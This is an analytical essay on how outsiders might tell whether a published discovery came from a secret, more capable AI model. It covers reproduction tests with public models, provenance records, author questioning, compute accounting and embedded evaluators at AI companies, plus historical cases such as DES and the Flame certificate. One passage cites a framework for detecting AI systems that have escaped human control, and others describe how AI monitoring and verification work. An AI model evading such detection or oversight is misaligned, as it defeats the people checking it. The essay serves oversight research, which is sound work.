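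The wording of the question can also give away part of the answer. A model asked for a counterexample learns that the conjecture is false, which the discoverers had to find out for themselves. In First Proof, one system tried to prove that the answer to a question was no when it was yes.

A few failed attempts mean little. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, 20 attempts will all fail about two times in three, but a team that made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. After *n* failures and no successes, the highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably plausible satisfies

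(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Twenty failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 15%, while 300 failures rule out rates above about 1%.

The budget for the test should match what the team that released the work could have spent. One run of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten First Proof problems cost $117. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent $4,799 on the same problems using the same model in a harness, a program that calls a model many times and organises its work. Abouzaid and colleagues found that harnesses can improve on the model they are built on, so an observer who sends a single prompt may underestimate what public AI can do.

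Hints are harder to standardise. When an unreleased OpenAI model tried an earlier set of First Proof problems in February, staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) admits that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation. But mathematicians who secretly used AI would probably have guided it too. An observer should therefore run the test both without hints and with help from an expert who has not read the published solution.

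Even encouragement can affect whether a model succeeds. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that Anthropic employees told an unreleased version of Claude to "believe in yourself" after its first run on the Riemann hypothesis failed. The model then improved a related bound in a day and a half, so a test that ended after the first run would have recorded a failure. That work used about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. The tokens would cost about $1,550 at the $50 per million that Willison gives as the price of Claude Fable 5.

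The test should use the best models that were publicly available when the team did the work. Researchers often test weaker ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026) looked at 4,014 papers that evaluated a model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. The median gap was 12.6 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since late 2024, so the gap equals about eleven months of recent progress. Testing models that far behind could make work done with public AI look as if it required a secret model nearly a year ahead.

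The test suits mathematics best, because nobody needs a laboratory to check the model's answers. For a drug, the observer would have to make and test the model's molecules. Counting only the company's own molecule as a success would avoid this step, but it would miss others that work just as well.

### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August 2026 provide a natural experiment because their origin is known. An internal version of Astra found them about a month before the public could use the model. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions "would cost roughly $2,000" at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison took that as the cost of each solution, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, took it as the cost of all ten. Even the higher total, $20,000, would be within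 reach of many research groups, though neither total includes the cost of attempting the problems that Astra failed to solve.

OpenAI said that claiming human authorship for proofs generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent how they were made. If three mathematicians had nevertheless posted the ten papers as their own, suspicious outsiders could have given the problems to public models.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, did almost exactly this, solving five of the ten within 24 hours with Claude Fable. According to the posts that Mowshowitz quotes, the model worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and Alpöge took extra care to prevent leaks. The model's training data ended in January 2026, so it could not have learned the August proofs in training. Only one of its five proofs, of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, used essentially the same argument as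 Astra's, and leaked solutions would probably have produced more matches.

Another of the ten results concerned non-sofic groups. Other users reported that both Fable and Sol had constructed such groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. This is weaker evidence because chat products can usually search the web.

On 2 August, a careful observer would have known that public AI could produce at least half of the results, and would naturally have concluded that the three mathematicians had used it skilfully on well-chosen problems. The work had actually been done with AI that was not publicly available.

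The choice of public model could easily have changed the verdict. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had worked for years on quantum parallel repetition, one of the ten problems. He had tried GPT-5.5 on it about a month earlier and made little progress. Alpöge's five solutions include this problem, if his numbering follows OpenAI's list. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that public AI could not solve it.

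Critics of OpenAI made too much of Alpöge's success. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, complained that the company had no control group, and Elliot Glazer, who suspected that Sol could have solved some of the problems, said the result fitted his view that Astra was not a step change. But OpenAI had published only problems that Astra solved. If two equally strong models each solved a random half of a long list, the second would solve about half of the problems that the first had solved, and Fable solved half of Astra's. A weaker model could get the same score if some of the problems were easier than others. Fable's five successes therefore show what public AI could do, but are weak evidence of how far ahead Astra was.

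Mowshowitz adds that Alpöge already knew which problems to try. OpenAI had to try many problems to find ten that Astra could solve, and anyone repeating the work could skip that search. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, proposes a fairer comparison that fixes a list of open problems in advance and counts every failure. But outsiders can't run a secret model on such a list.

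OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, at its release in early September, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, against 87.8% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for Sol. On a broader index of AI ability, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5 62.1. So an observer who had inferred from ten theorems that someone had an AI that was much stronger in every field would have been mistaken.

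A rival laboratory can also try to repeat a result with its own unreleased model. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Anthropic staff then gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Mythos, which also solved it, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. This suggests that a second company could have produced the result, but not necessarily that the public could have.

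### How far ahead unreleased models have been

If no public model can repeat a result, the result may have come from an ordinary product awaiting release. An observer can estimate how often to expect this from the known delays between a model's development and its release.

| Unreleased model | First public sign | When the public caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Q*, released as o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
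| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | July 2025 | After August 2025 | Probably several months |
| OpenAI's First Proof model | 14 February 2026 | By 1 June 2026, on similar problems | At most about 3½ months |
| Astra | 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | About 1 month |
| Claude research model that proved the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | Unknown |

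The Olympiad model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported on 28 August that the model's release was still months away, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. The First Proof row compares results on different sets of problems. In February, OpenAI thought its internal model had probably solved at least five of ten problems with some human help. By 1 June, public systems had solved seven of ten new problems without help.

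These lags are measured from when outsiders first heard of a model or saw its results, so its owner's real lead was longer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris estimates that joining a leading AI company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate covers safety research and company plans as well as models. He thinks competition pushes companies to release models quickly, but expects longer delays if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release them quickly.

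*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, found that half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected a public release. One participant suggested that companies would sell cheaper models trained to imitate the internal one. Tests of the public models would then underestimate the capabilities a company had internally.

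By late November 2026, Mills was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Her sources didn't say how many months ahead these models were, and if a company never releases a model, the lag has no end date. Still, on the record so far, if public models can match an unexplained result within a few months, a known company's next product explains it at least as well as a covert lead does. A covert lead would be the better explanation if the gap were much longer or the team had no link to any known laboratory.

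### What a failure can show

Public models also fail on problems that people solve without AI. Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT, gave First Proof a result about stretching four-dimensional boxes that he had proved as a postdoctoral researcher. He had spent a third of his time on it for about two weeks. None of the four systems made substantial progress. If he had published the result this year, an observer running this test might have suspected that a secret AI had produced it.

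A rough calculation shows how much a failure should count. Suppose an observer starts with a 60% probability of human work, 35% for undisclosed public AI and 5% for a stronger AI. Public systems failed on three of the ten human-solved First Proof problems, so the observer assumes a 30% chance of failure if people did the work. The assumed chance is 50% if a stronger AI did it, because Alpöge had solved half of Astra's problems after a day. It is 10% if public AI did it, because the observer may lack the team's luck or skill.

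| Explanation | Before the test | If public models fail | If public models succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Undisclosed public AI | 35% | 15% | 41% |
| Undisclosed stronger AI | 5% | 10% | 3% |

If public models fail to reproduce a result, the probability that a stronger AI produced it doubles, but human work remains by far the most likely explanation. Even if public models could never reproduce a secret model's results, a failure would be only about 3.3 times as probable if the secret model did the work as if humans did. For a famous problem that nearly every public model fails to solve, the ratio would be close to 1.

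Several results from one team can provide more evidence than one. If public models normally fail on 30% of comparable human results, they would fail on four in a row less than 1% of the time, assuming the four are independent. They may not be, since a brilliant geometer's theorems may all be hard for AI for the same reason that Guth's was.

Public AI may also fail to reproduce a result because the team behind it used a better working method. In April, First Proof's contributors tried several public models on the ten problems for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any. About a month later, stronger public models and harnesses solved seven. Anyone using the simpler method could have mistaken a team with a good harness for one with a secret AI.

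The test becomes less useful as public models improve. Once Astra was on sale in September, a team that had used it secretly in July would have looked like any other group using public AI. An observer would need to repeat the test with the models that were public in July, but companies withdraw old models. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which its developer lets people download, but open-weight models are usually weaker. *How far behind are open models* estimates that they trail the best closed models by eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

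A later open-weight model might be as strong as July's best closed model, but its training data could include the published proof. An observer should therefore run the test within days of a suspicious result and save the prompts, the costs and every failed attempt, because it may be impossible to repeat the test fairly a year later.

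## Checking records and questioning the named authors

People who make a discovery themselves usually leave traces of how they got there, such as failed experiments, half-finished drafts and emails to colleagues about whether a step works. These traces make up the discovery's provenance record, which shows more about where an idea came from than the finished paper does. The record is mostly private, so an observer has to get it through someone with the right to demand it, or question the authors instead.

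### What research leaves behind

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Which routes the team tried first | Many researchers throw them away, and a team testing an AI's suggestions has failures too |
| Dated notebooks | When an idea first appeared, and in whose handwriting | An idea copied from an AI looks the same on the page as one the writer had |
| Drafts and version histories | Whether an argument grew in stages or arrived complete | Some people work on paper and type up only the final version |
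| Purchases | When a laboratory began work on a molecule or material | The laboratory needs the same supplies whoever had the idea |
| Correspondence | Confusion, disagreement and changes of mind | Colleagues can argue sincerely about an idea that none of them had |
| Computing logs and bills | Which AI models a team used, and how much | Most teams now use AI for other tasks, and the logs cover only known machines |

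The notebook pages just before the key idea are often the most informative. Suppose a battery team's notebook records eight months of failed electrolytes from one chemical family. One morning a compound from a different family appears, in nearly the right proportions, and every later page refines it. An observer would expect some record of what prompted the switch, such as an article someone had read or a contaminated sample that behaved oddly. Its absence is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the idea came from an AI, since people also have sudden ideas. Henri Poincaré said that one of his best mathematical ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus.

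Of the records in the table, only computing records can readily show whether the team used public AI or something stronger. A provider's bill may list the model and how heavily the team used it. If the logs of a key calculation list a model unknown to outsiders, the observer has learned something that studying the proof or molecule could not reveal.

Copies held by outsiders, such as a supplier's invoices or emails in a recipient's mailbox, are more reliable than the team's own. The dates in a version history are less reliable because they often come from the author's own computer.

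### Who can demand the records

A journal can ask authors for their data and can reject or retract a paper if they refuse, but it can't search their offices. Funders have more power. US federal agencies may examine documents connected with a grant, and recipients must normally keep them for three years after the final financial report. Those documents may account for the spending in detail but contain little about where the idea came from.

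Universities can secure notebooks and computers when someone accuses a federally funded researcher of misconduct. Hiding an AI's contribution may not count as misconduct, because the federal definition of plagiarism covers taking "another person's ideas" without credit, and an AI is not a person. The findings may also stay confidential, as they did in the MIT case.

The US Food and Drug Administration can inspect the records of human trials and of the animal safety studies that support a drug application. But its laboratory rules exclude basic exploratory studies, the stage in which the drug molecule was found.

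Patent courts can examine earlier stages of the work. In a dispute over who conceived an invention, US courts don't accept an inventor's word without corroboration, such as a dated document or a witness. Opponents can demand notebooks and emails and question the inventors under oath. But somebody has to bring the case, and courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents from the public. Since 2013, US patents have gone to the first inventor to file rather than the first to invent, so companies have less reason to keep the signed and witnessed notebooks that used to settle such disputes.

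### How ghostwriting came to light

The closest documented precedent is ghostwriting in medicine, where drug companies paid professional writers to draft articles that academics then signed. In 1998 Annette Flanagin and colleagues reported a survey of the corresponding author of each of 809 articles in six medical journals. Based on their answers, 11% of the articles had an unnamed author, compared with 7.9% in a repeat survey of articles from 2008.

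Both surveys depended on authors' willingness to admit that contributors had gone unnamed. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues instead compared protocols with published articles for 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in the Copenhagen area had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of the trials, or 75%, the article did not name someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript. Most of the missing people were statisticians. The samples and definitions differ too much to attribute the whole gap between this rate and the surveys' rates to the method, but the protocols did name people whom the articles left out.

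When patients sued Merck over its painkiller Vioxx, the company had to hand over internal documents. Joseph Ross and colleagues, who had been consultants for the patients' side, described these documents in 2008. One draft of a trial report had "External author?" in place of the first author's name, and the published version listed academics first. Merck disputed the researchers' account and said the academics had made real contributions. In 2009 a US court released about 1,500 documents from lawsuits over hormone treatments made by Wyeth. They showed that writers paid by Wyeth had played a major part in 26 papers supporting the treatments, and the papers did not disclose the company's role.

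The published papers had been available for years without readers exposing the ghostwriting from the text. It came out incidentally, in lawsuits brought by patients who believed the drugs had harmed them. An undisclosed AI contribution to a successful drug could also surface by accident, a decade late, but one to a theorem probably wouldn't, because theorems rarely lead to injury lawsuits.

Ghostwriting also involved many people. Companies hired agencies, agencies hired writers, and all of them sent invoices and comments on drafts. Hiding an AI's contribution takes far fewer people, so the absence of an incriminating email is weaker evidence that nothing was hidden than it would have been at Wyeth. The survey figures can't serve as a base rate for hidden AI contributions either, but they show that respected researchers will put their names to work they did not do, which some observers might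 otherwise have thought too unlikely to consider.

### Questioning the authors

Anyone can question an author after a talk. Useful questions include why the team chose its approach, what it tried first and how the method would change for a similar problem.

After someone presents Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a questioner can test their understanding by asking whether infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A small change to the proof shows that they do. Multiplying together any finite list of such primes, then multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1, gives a number that also leaves remainder 3. At least one of its prime factors must leave remainder 3 too, and that factor can't be on the list. The questioner can then ask the same about remainder 1. The natural change is to add 1 instead of subtracting it, but this fails. Starting from the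 prime 5 gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. Someone who understands the proof will soon see where it breaks, but someone who has memorised it may not.

One objection to questioning the named authors is that people can fully understand a proof they did not find, as students regularly do. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood Claude's 3SUM algorithm well enough to simplify it, and would easily have answered questions about variants if they had claimed it as their own. The engineers in Tegmark's story had also mastered the Omega team's techniques.

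Questions about how an idea was developed are harder to prepare for than questions about the mathematics. A person who learned the idea from an AI has no memory of the wrong turns that led to it, and would have to decline to answer or invent some. An observer can question co-authors separately and compare their accounts with the notebooks. Even a front team that doesn't know it is one can help, if someone asks where the idea came from. Tegmark's engineers would honestly have named researchers at another site, and those researchers would have named somewhere else. It would be very odd if everyone in the chain understood the idea but nobody remembered coming up with it.

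Honest authors can also do badly when questioned. In a paper with six authors, perhaps only one can explain the hardest step. People forget, and they describe the work as more orderly than it was without meaning to deceive. Some are poor speakers or are answering in their third language.

Nobody has measured how well such questioning works, so any figures are guesses. Suppose 95% of genuine discoverers can handle a closely related problem, and so can 60% of people who only learned the result. An observer who starts with a 10% probability of a hidden AI contribution would raise it to 47% after a poor answer but lower it only to about 7% after a good one. If 15% of genuine discoverers fail instead of 5%, because of nerves or divided work, a poor answer raises the probability to only 23%. Neither answer helps to distinguish public AI from a stronger system, since the author had to learn the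 result in both cases.

### What mathematicians asked for in September 2026

Mathematicians who make important advances already face a form of public questioning, since they regularly give talks and answer colleagues' questions. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI laboratories, describes the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The mathematicians who wrote the recommendations had surveyed their field after OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had many results. They received more than 600 replies and say that a "clear plurality", which may be less than a majority, supported the recommendations.

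The recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, the laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how it chose the problem and how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. The document encourages laboratories to release the model's first output, unedited.

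That second list is close to an ideal provenance record for an AI discovery, but it is recommended only when human understanding is missing. A team that thoroughly learned an AI's proof could post it, defend it in seminars and satisfy this part of the document without publishing any prompts, though the team would be ignoring the Leiden Declaration's call for disclosure.

Mathematicians credited with a celebrated theorem normally accept invitations to explain it, so a refusal by all of them would be unusual. It would be only weak evidence that an AI produced the proof, though, because shy or exhausted people refuse invitations too.

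### Borrowing from arms control

Researchers who study how to enforce agreements on AI also need to find work that someone has a motive to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could support a ban on some kinds of research into AI. Several of them would also help to find discoveries made with a secret AI.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission provides a model by giving informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Search warrants could also turn up useful evidence, because research is difficult and researchers tend to write things down.

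Scher suggests requiring organisations that inspectors already know about to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing work, which inspectors could request and compare with the organisation's products. This comparison suits AI-generated breakthroughs well, because a company that launches nine new catalysts should have notes on the origin of all nine. Another idea is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is going on. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a very competent adversary.

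Rights of this kind can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. It also lets member states demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, but no country has ever done so.

Accounting for computing time sounds more objective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that records what its chips do, lets inspectors check the records, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days, and inspectors can verify 7 million. The remaining 200,000 would not be enough to train even DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024, which took about 2.8 million.

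Using an existing model takes far less computing time than training one. If solving an open problem costs $2,000, on the higher reading of OpenAI's August figure, and a chip-hour costs $2, each solution needs 1,000 chip-hours. The unexplained time would then be enough for 200 solutions if every attempt succeeded, or about 18 if only 9% did, as in OpenAI's October release. Such accounting might reveal that someone was training a secret model, but it would probably miss the discoveries the model later made. Inspectors would also have to know that the data centre exists, and Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

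Testing models for unexplained jumps in ability has the same limitation. Inspectors can't test a model that nobody has shown them.

### Means that do not match the output

Open-source intelligence uses material that anyone can obtain, such as company filings, job advertisements and public code. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using it to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One of their 12 observable traces is "capability-goal mismatch", the use of very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal, such as attacking a minor website with techniques that normally require a state's resources.

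An observer of discoveries can adapt this by comparing what an organization produces with the resources it has. Suppose a start-up with eleven employees, one rented laboratory and no electrochemist patents a battery that large companies have failed to build for ten years. Company registers would show who owns the start-up and how much money it has raised, and job advertisements would show which skills it has been looking for. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor, but of only medium value for their own purpose.

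When a result seems beyond the named authors' means, the observer should look for a university licence, a contract laboratory or a parent company that explains it before suspecting AI. If none turns up, the next possibility is public AI. The mismatch suggests a covert lead in AI only if public models couldn't have done the work either. Even then, the named team could be a front for somebody else who had the resources.

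Other traces are less useful here. Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the strongest models, but outsiders can rarely see it, and an owner that runs a model on its own machines generates no such traffic. They also list activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of uninterrupted changes to a code library, but rate it low because it is easy to imitate. Nobody has validated their framework on a real case of an AI beyond human control or of hidden authorship.

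### Assessors inside the AI companies

Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have been able to look inside two of the companies most likely to have stronger AI than the public knows about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun receiving "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

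This is a change from June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's report (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

METR had already spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

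Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy within a week.

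OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may get access to models from different stages of training, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

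Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes a condition that matters for any test based on questioning, which is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

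Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings. A covert lead would involve an internal-only model, so the public could not tell from Transluce's silence whether there was such a lead.

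These assessors look for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, and none of them is tasked with checking who made a company's published discoveries. One might still come across a hidden AI contribution, since it would show up in model records and conversations with staff. But they work only in companies that invited them, and those companies already say openly that they have stronger models than the public can use. No comparable team works in a drug maker, a defence ministry or a battery start-up.

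## Earlier cases in which outsiders inferred secret knowledge

Most observers will never see the private records of a company that is hiding something, but outsiders have sometimes worked out from public evidence alone that somebody knew more than they had published. For each of the six cases here, it helps to ask what outsiders could see, what they inferred, how long it took them and whether they were right.

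### An unsigned solution in 1697

In June 1696, Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. The answer is a cycloid, the path a point on the rim of a rolling wheel follows. At Gottfried Leibniz's suggestion, Bernoulli extended the deadline and sent the problem directly to Isaac Newton. Lynge's *The Brachistochrone Problem*, a rare-book dealer's account, says Bernoulli and Leibniz took Newton's silence since June as a sign that he was stuck. Newton sent a solution in January 1697, saying he had found it the day the problem arrived. The *Philosophical Transactions* in London printed it without his name, and Bernoulli recognised him as the author within months.

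Johann Bernoulli is famous for saying that he knew the lion by its claw, but Today in Science History's *Johann Bernoulli Quotes* says only that he "reportedly" used the phrase. It takes the Latin from a history published in 1803. Of the six people who solved the problem, only Newton lived in England, so Bernoulli hardly needed to recognise his style. According to the biographical article *Bernoulli Johann*, Leibniz had predicted solutions from just five people: himself, Johann Bernoulli and his brother Jacob, the Marquis de l'Hospital and Newton. All five solved it, and the sixth solver was Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus.

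Bernoulli also only had to match a solution to a man whose ability was well known, while an observer looking for a covert lead has to infer that an unknown solver exists.

### Missing papers on nuclear fission

By 1939, physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which then releases more neutrons. If two of these neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of splits doubles with each generation. After 80 doublings it reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. This was all published, so any nuclear physicist could see why a government might want to stop further papers.

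In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron, according to the Nuclear Museum. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flyorov came across recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. Scientific Russia's profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, about two years before Flyorov inferred that the work was secret.

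Missing papers are evidence of secrecy only if papers would normally have appeared. If a subject usually produces five a month, the Poisson chance of seeing none for three months is e^(−15), or about one in three million. That rules out chance but not other causes, such as the war taking many physicists away from their usual research. The bookseller Ptak describes another supposed clue, that Americans never responded to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission, but points out that the Nazi–Soviet pact also gave them a good reason to ignore it.

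An observer of AI companies could look for similar gaps. The flat efficiency records in the August 2026 note on discovery might mean companies were withholding results. Flyorov had better evidence, because a steady flow of papers had stopped.

### The tables inside DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data such as bank transfers. The cipher scrambles 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it combines key bits with half of the data and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published every entry in the tables but not the reasons for choosing them.

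Experts soon saw that the entries were not random. At a government workshop in September 1976, the designer confirmed this and said random entries would have been less secure. He would not publish the design rules because some of them coincided with classified ones. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) says that most participants accepted this explanation. One participant had analysed the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that hid a trap-door, a secret way for the cipher's makers to break it. So outsiders had found the anomaly before DES was adopted, but they couldn't interpret it.

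They lacked a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published around 1990. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The symbol ⊕ stands for comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If the cipher combines inputs *a* and *b* with the same unknown key bits *k*, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input. The output difference is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. In the first DES table, the input difference 110100 gives the output difference 0010 in 16 cases out of 64, where an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give four. By following likely differences through the rounds, the attacker can eventually work out the key.

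The DES tables make this very expensive. The attacker's best pattern affects three neighbouring tables in every second round, and each time all three must give an output difference of zero. The chance of that is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234.

It has to happen six times, and 234⁶ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that replacing the tables in DES with random ones made it very easy to break. Putting the same eight tables in a different order could reduce the number of messages needed for the attack to about 2³⁸, or 275 billion, and changing a single entry could also weaken the cipher. Designers who had never heard of the attack would have been very unlikely to choose such resistant tables. An encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL says this strongly suggested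 that IBM had known about the technique in the 1970s.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), told Biham and Shamir shortly before their book went to press that the design team had already known about differential cryptanalysis. The team had known the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, later published the design rules. One was that, for a given input difference, no output difference could occur in more than a quarter of cases. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the team had kept the rules secret because they would have revealed a method that could break many other ciphers.

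The correct inference therefore came about fifteen years after the design, and no evidence has emerged for the early suspicion of a trap-door. Outsiders could also get an idea from the tables of what the designers had not known. A later attack, linear cryptanalysis, needs less data, and Coppersmith recalls that the team's list did not include a rule that would have protected better against it. An observer could examine an unexplained product in the same way, looking for problems its makers failed to solve as well as those they solved surprisingly well.

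Even so, outsiders could not tell from the tables who had contributed what. The designer told the 1976 workshop that the published draft was exactly what his team had submitted. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that Dickie George, an NSA official, said the agency had changed the tables before DES became a standard but had added no backdoor. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the agency made its changes before IBM submitted the design.

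### A forged certificate in the Flame malware

In May 2012, security researchers found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. It spread disguised as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature.

A digital signature covers a short fingerprint of a file instead of the whole file. Here the fingerprint came from MD5, a function that reduces a file of any length to 128 bits. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but weaknesses in MD5 allow an attack that takes less computation, the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker starts with two different beginnings, one harmless and one dangerous, and calculates data to add to each so that their fingerprints match. An attacker who gets the harmless version signed can then copy the signature to the dangerous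 one.

Marc Stevens, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, had helped invent the published version of this attack. He had only one of the two matching files, but he had developed software for such cases. The extra data in two matching files can differ in only a few ways that make the attack practical. The software tries each of these, reconstructs the calculation for the missing file and checks whether both calculations end with the same fingerprint. Flame's certificate passed this check, which an ordinary file would almost never do.

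Stevens had expected to find his own method, which became public in June 2009, but he found an unknown variant. CWI announced this within a week of his starting work. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* reports that he thought it reasonable to assume that work on the variant had begun before June 2009. Flame had been in use since at least 2010, so outsiders took about two years to notice the program but only days to recognise that its makers had an unpublished method.

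This is firmer evidence than the missing fission papers because anyone can recheck the certificate. But it shows only that the method differed from the published one, not that it was better. Fillinger and Stevens write in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that the first analysis left many questions open about the techniques and how much computation they required, and they set out to recover more of the method. Similarly, a proof by an unfamiliar method does not necessarily come from a stronger mathematician or AI.

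### An invention that outsiders missed

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. In a toy version of RSA, a public-key method, the receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone can find the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but factoring becomes impractical when the two primes are hundreds of digits long.

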